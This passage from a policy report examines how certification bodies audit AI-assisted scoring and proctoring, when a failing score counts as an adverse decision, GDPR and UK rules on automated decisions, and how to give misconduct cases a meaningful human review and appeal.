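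A supplier's certificate can't replace an audit of the decisions themselves. ANSI describes ISO/IEC 42006:2025 as setting requirements for auditing and certifying AI management systems. A certificate for such a system covers how an organisation manages its AI and can't show whether the Council's candidates got the right marks.

The draft requires internal audits at least once every 12 months, or less often if the management system has proved stable. A certification body should hesitate to use that exception for AI, because the supplier can end the stability with one update. A reasonable timetable for the Council would be:

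| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Monthly | A few live answers, and a fixed set of old ones |
| Quarterly | Flag, override and refusal rates for each group |
| Yearly | A full audit, with stratified samples and blind re-marking |
| At once | A new model version or new instructions, a shift in the monthly checks, a gap between groups above the set limit, several similar complaints |

The fixed set helps explain **drift**, a gradual or sudden change in how well a system performs. If the AI gives lower marks in June to the same 200 answers it scored in May, the change comes from the model rather than the candidates. If marks on the old answers are steady but the AI and the examiners increasingly disagree about new ones, the likely cause is something new in the answers, such as a question the model handles badly, or a change in the examiners' standards. The fixed set can also reveal small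 changes. If individual marks typically vary by 0.8 between runs, the standard error of the average change is 0.8/√200 ≈ 0.06, so an average shift of 0.2 marks would be easy to detect.

An update can also change which groups a model is less accurate for. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared several models on medical images. With basic instructions, GPT-5 was less accurate for Black women than for white or Hispanic women, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate for Asian women. With two other styles of instruction, the significant racial differences among women disappeared. Several of the differences were barely significant, so some may be due to chance. Even so, a bias audit of one model with one set of instructions is weak evidence about a different model or different instructions. The fixed set should therefore include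 enough answers from each major group to show a change.

### What published audits have found and changed

Certification bodies appear to have published hardly any audits of their own AI-assisted decisions, though researchers and regulators have published more. *Watching the watchers* (2022) tested five systems for facial recognition, which remote proctoring uses to verify identity, on three collections of photographs. FaceAPI had error rates of about 1 per cent or less for every racial group in one collection and 18 to 23 per cent for every group in another. Facenet did worst on Asian faces in the first collection and best on them in the second. A supplier's bias test on its own photographs may therefore reveal little about how well the system works for candidates in poor light at home. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) notes that there is little peer-reviewed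 evidence that remote proctoring is effective at detecting cheating.

Some audits clearly change results. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that a Galveston middle school that had received a D gained six points after the Texas review of typed answers, bringing its rating to 75. The evidence that audits prevent later failures is weaker. Ofqual's *CAE Undertaking* (2020) describes an audit of Cambridge English that ended in January 2020 and found significant weaknesses in every area it covered. Later concerns included errors in marking keys. Cambridge English promised improvements, and Ofqual, satisfied with the steps the company had taken, closed the case in December 2022. The IELTS fault, which also involved answer keys, began eight months later.

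An independent audit traced that fault to a modernisation programme that began in June 2019, before Ofqual's first audit ended. Cambridge English accepted that it had introduced changes without adequate analysis, documentation or testing. Cambridge English could therefore have fixed every weakness the 2020 audit identified and still introduced a new one in the replacement system.

The second undertaking is stricter. It requires progress updates every two months, written reports after each phase, three reviews of how well the changes worked and a signed statement of compliance by 30 October 2027 (Ofqual, 2026). A small certification body does not need anything so elaborate. A few months after correcting a fault, and again after any major change to the system, it can draw a new random sample and have experts re-mark it blind to check whether the error persists.

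## Human review of adverse decisions and appeals

A person must review each case in which the Board plans to cancel a candidate's score, even if an audit has shown that its proctoring software is sound in general. This review should preferably happen before the decision takes effect. NCCA requires this for adverse decisions, and ISO requires an appeal process as well. It is less clear whether an ordinary fail is an adverse decision, and how much a reviewer has to do before the review counts.

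### Is a failing score an adverse decision?

Under Standard 5, NCCA's guidance requires a human-led review before an adverse decision becomes final, so a right of appeal afterwards is not enough. Under Standard 7, AI must not make the final determination. A review probably still counts as human-led if software assembles the file, as long as a person examines it and can change the outcome.

For the meaning of "adverse", the guidance refers to a commentary on Standard 6. NCCA's *Standards for the Accreditation of Certification Programs* (2021), in the draft that preceded the final vote, has an open list there. Adverse decisions "include but are not limited to disciplinary actions, or denial of eligibility or recertification". Applied to the Board, the list gives roughly these results:

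| Decision | Adverse? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an application | Yes | On the list |
| Refusing recertification | Yes | On the list |
| Withdrawing a certificate for misconduct | Yes | A disciplinary action |
| Cancelling a score for cheating | Almost certainly | A disciplinary action in all but name |
| Refusing an accommodation | Probably | Not on the list, but it can keep someone out of the examination |
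| Failing score | Probably not | Not on the list, and other rules cover it |

NCCA's list of adverse decisions is better read as excluding failed exams, although NCCA does not say so explicitly. The broader reading has some support because the list is open and failing keeps a person from the certificate just as a refused application does. But failing is the most common bad outcome in certification, so NCCA is unlikely to have left it out by accident. The 2021 draft requires a retesting policy separate from the policy on reconsidering adverse decisions, and it mentions failed candidates only in connection with retesting. The 2025 guidance also exempts programmes from reviewing every score individually, which would make little sense if every failing score needed its own review.

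The choice matters a great deal to the Council, which has 6,000 fails a year. It already reviews the 2,400 written answers nearest the passing score, and about half of those belong to candidates who failed. If every fail counted as an adverse decision, examiners would need to read another 4,800 answers before the Council released the results, which would take 480 hours a year. In the Council's trial year, only 60 of the AI's wrong results were further from the passing score than the answers it reviews. If half of those were wrongful fails and reviewers caught 70 per cent of them, the extra reading would spare about 21 people a wrongful fail and take about 23 hours for each.

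A method that takes less examiner time might satisfy even the stricter reading. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,800 would have failed even with full marks for the written task. A person could confirm those results from a list. Examiners would then read only the other 1,800 answers, which would take 180 hours, and would still find the same 21 errors. The Council could reasonably use this method whatever NCCA's definition turns out to be.

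A wrong answer from a chatbot falls outside the definition because it is not a decision. But NCCA requires qualified staff to be available when someone disputes what a chatbot told them, and advises programmes to let people explain the dispute and ask for human review. If the Board's chatbot told Petrie that her army experience did not count, she could have a person correct it, but only if she suspected the answer was wrong.

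### Data protection law and decisions without people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, can apply to an American certification body that offers its examinations to people in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a certificate that a job depends on would very likely count as such an effect. The law allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

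A certification body would struggle to rely on either the necessity exception or the consent exception. Examiners and proctors made these decisions for decades, so automation is convenient but hardly necessary. Consent must be freely given, and a technician who needs the certificate to keep her job cannot freely refuse.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much riskier to try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve what the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no remedy, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated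 and SCHUFA would not have been required to explain it.

A proctoring company's risk score looks rather similar to a credit score. If the Board cancelled nearly every result with a risk score above 90, the company's calculation could count as the decision, even though a Board employee signed each letter. The judgment was about credit, and the court did not specify how much reliance is too much. But a body has a good defence if its reviewers watch the recording with the risk score hidden, because they cannot draw strongly on a score they have not seen.

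An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of human review in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud, and said employees had checked the cases. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers were accused of fraud based on patterns in software logs, which is close to what a candidate faces after a proctoring flag.

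The United Kingdom loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they inform the person affected and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older restrictions still apply to sensitive data, which include health data and the facial measurements that software uses to identify someone.

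UK law would therefore let the Council send out automated fails and offer human review afterwards. But NCCA's rule for adverse decisions requires human review before a fail is sent, and ISO's final draft forbids certification bodies from delegating certification decisions. An accredited body therefore gains little from the change in the law, except perhaps for minor decisions that neither accreditor's rules cover.

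European law also helps candidates see the evidence behind a decision. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled for Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed a professional examination and wanted to see his script. It held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, which the candidate may ask to see, although this right does not cover the examination questions. In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that a person affected by an automated decision may ask for an intelligible explanation of how the organisation used their data to reach it, and that providing a formula is not enough.

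### Telling a review from a formality

The terms "meaningful" and "symbolic" are hard to apply to a particular reviewer. The EDPS checklist, published in May 2026, is more concrete, but meeting every item would not prove that a body had complied with the law.

The checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people, such as those in disciplinary proceedings. A second reviewer who sees "upheld" already written on the file is not reviewing it independently. Two reviewers who have read the same AI-written summary are not independent either, because both will miss whatever it leaves out. The checklist also suggests recording how often reviewers agree. If two of the Board's reviewers agreed on all 200 flags in a year, the Board should ask whether the second reviewer was examining the cases.

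Other items concern working conditions. Reviewers should not have other tasks while reviewing, and those who handle serious or distressing cases should get breaks. Even a conscientious manager would not meet the first requirement if she approved cancellations between phone calls. The evidence must also let someone trace every decision to its grounds, so a file containing only a risk score and a signature is not enough.

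Some of the advice needs adapting. The EDPS recommends showing users the system's confidence score, but the Board should show it, like an AI's mark, only after the reviewer has recorded her own view. The checklist also calls for a tie-breaking procedure when reviewers disagree with each other or with a system's high-confidence output. Under NCCA's rules, a system's output doesn't count as a vote on an adverse decision, so a tie can only arise between reviewers. When two reviewers disagree about misconduct, it seems fairer to drop the case than to send it to a senior manager, who is likely to worry more about the examination's reputation than about one candidate.

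### From the evidence file to the appeal

If two reviewers uphold a proctoring flag and the Board opens a misconduct case, it should start with an evidence file containing the recording, the computer logs, the candidate's answers, the session notes and the rule the candidate may have broken. ISO's February 2025 draft requires enough information to support a certification decision and to trace it if there is an appeal. The Board should immediately tell the proctoring company to preserve the recording. The *Appeals Policy* (2024) of NREMT, which certifies ambulance staff in the United States, gives people 45 days to appeal. A company that deleted its videos after 30 days would destroy the evidence while the candidate could still appeal.

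The person who decides a flagged case should have had no part in flagging it. ISO's draft partly achieves this by barring anyone who took part in the candidate's examination or training from making the certification decision. For example, an examiner who re-marked one of Petrie's answers could not approve her certificate. It is debatable whether reviewing a proctoring recording counts as taking part in the examination, but the Board should assume it does. The Board may pay the proctoring company to review flags, but the draft does not let it outsource the certification decision. Cancelling a passing score amounts to refusing certification, so the Board must make that decision itself.

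The candidate should give her account before the Board decides, since she may know something that no recording shows. Surprisingly, neither NCCA's guidance nor ISO's draft expressly requires this. She needs to know the exact times in question, what the Board thinks she did and which rule she is accused of breaking, because "irregular behaviour" is too vague to answer. If the clip shows exam questions still in use, she can watch it under supervision.

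The Board must then take her account seriously. An American case from long before AI proctoring illustrates this duty. Brian Dalton's SAT score rose by 410 points between two sittings in 1991. The increase led ETS, which ran the test, to review his score, and a handwriting expert doubted that the same person had written both papers. ETS invited Dalton to submit information, and he sent evidence that he had been ill at the first sitting and had taken a preparation course before the second, along with statements from people who had seen him in the room. In 1995 New York's highest court held that ETS had breached its contract with him by failing to consider this material in good faith. The court ordered ETS to evaluate his evidence properly, but not to release the score.

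Next comes the standard of proof, meaning how sure the Board must be. Neither accreditor sets one. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate cheated, and suppose that wrongly cancelling an honest candidate's score is *k* times as harmful as letting a cheat's score stand. The expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) if the Board cancels and *p* if it does not, so it should cancel only if

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

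If the harms are equal, the Board needs to be more than 50 per cent sure, which is the "balance of probabilities" that civil courts use. If a wrongful cancellation is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent, and at 19 times it is 95 per cent. In the Council's proctoring example, about three quarters of the candidates whose flags the first reviewer upheld had cheated. Under the balance of probabilities, the Council could cancel all 194 of their scores, including those of about 50 honest people, which is too many when an accusation can affect someone's whole career.

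A high threshold for finding misconduct is risky in this field because a technician who cheated may be unable to repair a pump. For the few cases that remain in real doubt after the candidate has responded, the Board could withhold the score, make no finding of misconduct and offer a free resit at a test centre. This would take a day of an honest candidate's time, but it would require anyone who cheated to show that they can do the work. The Board should still review this outcome as carefully as any other adverse decision, or it will become the default for every weak case.

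The decision letter should state what the Board found, on what evidence, and why it accepted or rejected the candidate's explanation. ISO's draft limits certification decisions to matters related to the scheme's requirements, so the letter shouldn't mention that the candidate was rude to the proctor unless the scheme's code of conduct covers rudeness. NREMT's notices list the action, the reasons, any rule the person is alleged to have broken, and the time allowed for an appeal, which is a sensible minimum. If the body used AI, the letter should also state what the system contributed.

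An appeal is the last step, and ISO defines it broadly enough to cover any decision about the person's desired certification status, so Petrie could appeal a fail even if NCCA does not consider it adverse. ISO's draft requires the procedure to be public, impartial and timely, but sets no deadline in days. The certification body must acknowledge the appeal, report the outcome and formally notify the appellant when the process ends. It must also gather the information needed to judge the appeal, so it should not reject one merely because the candidate could not obtain the logs herself.

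Under the draft, people who had no part in the original decision must decide the appeal, or review and approve the outcome. The rule for complaints is almost the same, but it lets a certification body with too few people find another impartial arrangement. The rule for appeals has no such exception, so a body with three employees may have to borrow panel members from another certification body, which the definition of personnel allows. ISO/IEC's published edition keeps separate clauses for certification decisions, appeals and complaints, and Anastasopoulos lists independent decision makers and clear timelines among its key expectations.

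The appeals panel is usually a candidate's last recourse before going to court. According to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Complaints against NCCA Accredited Programs*, NCCA acts only on evidence that a programme broke one of its accreditation standards, and appeals against individual decisions must go to the certifying body. A candidate could complain to NCCA that nobody reviewed her case, but not that the reviewer reached the wrong decision.

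### One cancelled score, two records

Marsh, another of the Board's candidates, scores 91 out of 120, above the passing score of 84. The proctoring software flags his session because the exam page lost focus five times, and gives the session a risk score of 92 out of 100. Two reviewers at the proctoring company uphold the flag.

In the first version, a manager at the Board opens the company's one-page report at 14.02. It gives the risk score and the words "suspicious activity confirmed". She cancels the result at 14.03, and Marsh receives a letter about "irregularities". On day 40 he appeals, explaining that he used his employer's laptop, which kept installing updates. The same manager replies that the software and two reviewers all reached the same conclusion. Nobody can check his explanation, because the company deleted the recording on day 30.

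In the second version, a case officer who has not seen the risk score receives the recording and the logs. Three of the five losses of focus coincide with update messages, so she drops them. But at minutes 62 and 71, Marsh selected the text of a question, another window opened for about 40 seconds, and he then changed his answer. She sends him the two times and offers to show him the clips. He replies that updates explain these too and that he often selects text as he reads. She finds no update at either time and no other question where he selected text. The screen recording shows both questions in a chatbot's window. A second officer reaches the same conclusion without knowing hers, and the Board cancels the score. Marsh appeals, and a panel of two people new to the case upholds the decision.

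Marsh cheated and lost his score in both versions, so the outcome says nothing about the quality of the review. The record does:

| | Done badly | Done well |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence opened | A one-page report, for one minute | The recording, logs and changed answers |
| Parts of the flag rejected | None | Three of five, each with a reason |
| Candidate's account | Arrived after the decision, and nobody checked it | Arrived before the decision, and the officer tested it against the logs |
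| Reason in the letter | "Irregularities" | Two times, the rule, and what the screen showed |
| People | One manager for both the decision and the appeal | Two officers and a separate panel |
| What could have changed the result | Nothing in the file | Updates at minutes 62 and 71 |

The last row is probably the best test. If updates had explained all five events, the manager's file would have been the same and an honest candidate would have lost his certificate, while the officer's file would have ended in a dismissal. Time spent is weaker evidence, because a reviewer can leave a recording playing while she does something else.

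### What appeal figures can show

Certification bodies seem to publish very little about how often appeals succeed. The 2021 draft of NCCA's Standards requires programs to publish how many candidates they examined, how many passed and how many people hold the certificate, but not how many candidates appealed or how many appeals succeeded. Adding those two numbers would take almost no extra work.

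School examinations are the closest comparison. Ofqual's figures for England's GCSE and A-level examinations in summer 2019 show that about a fifth of the grades that schools and colleges challenged were changed, and that these changes affected roughly 1 per cent of all grades. Like the results of the Texas tests that Dallas had rescored, these figures cannot show how often the original marking was wrong, because schools choose which results to challenge. Reviewers in England are also limited to correcting errors, and may not change a mark just because they would have been slightly more generous.

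A low number of successful appeals does not show that scoring is accurate. Suppose 130 of the Council's 6,000 failed candidates should have passed. If one in ten of them appeals, along with 287 candidates who deserved to fail, the Council receives 300 appeals. Even a perfect panel would reverse only 13, or about 4 per cent. The Council might take this as proof of accurate scoring, even though 117 competent technicians who did not appeal would still have no certificate.

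### Does reviewing every adverse decision cost too much?

Under the narrower definition of an adverse decision, human review costs little enough for a small body to afford. The Board refuses 400 applications a year, and a person could review them in 100 hours at 15 minutes each. If eight flags a year become misconduct cases and each takes five hours, that adds 40 hours. The total of 140 hours is less than two minutes for each of the Board's 4,400 applications, which a small fee increase would cover. Review would be much harder to afford if every fail counted as adverse, which is another reason to prefer the narrower definition.

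High costs can also be a sign of poor software. The EDPS argues that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm is badly designed, and that an organisation should deal with the risks before using it. If the Board's reviewers overturned 120 of 400 recommended refusals, the Board would do better to fix or drop the software than to hire another reviewer.

A more serious objection is that review favours people who complain. An appeal takes time, confidence and fluent writing, and some candidates can pay a lawyer. Those who wrongly believe that computers cannot make mistakes will not appeal. This is a problem with relying on appeals and a reason to review adverse decisions before they are issued, because then nobody has to ask. For the same reason, the Board should tell every candidate in plain language what AI did in her case and how to challenge it, and should charge no fee for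 a successful appeal.

Reviewing adverse decisions still tilts results in candidates' favour, so the Board also needs its audits of favourable ones. Appeals alone are not enough either. If an appeal by Petrie had revealed the scoring model's trouble with the army's name for a pump alarm, the Board would still have had to search for similar answers from other candidates, whether or not they had complained.
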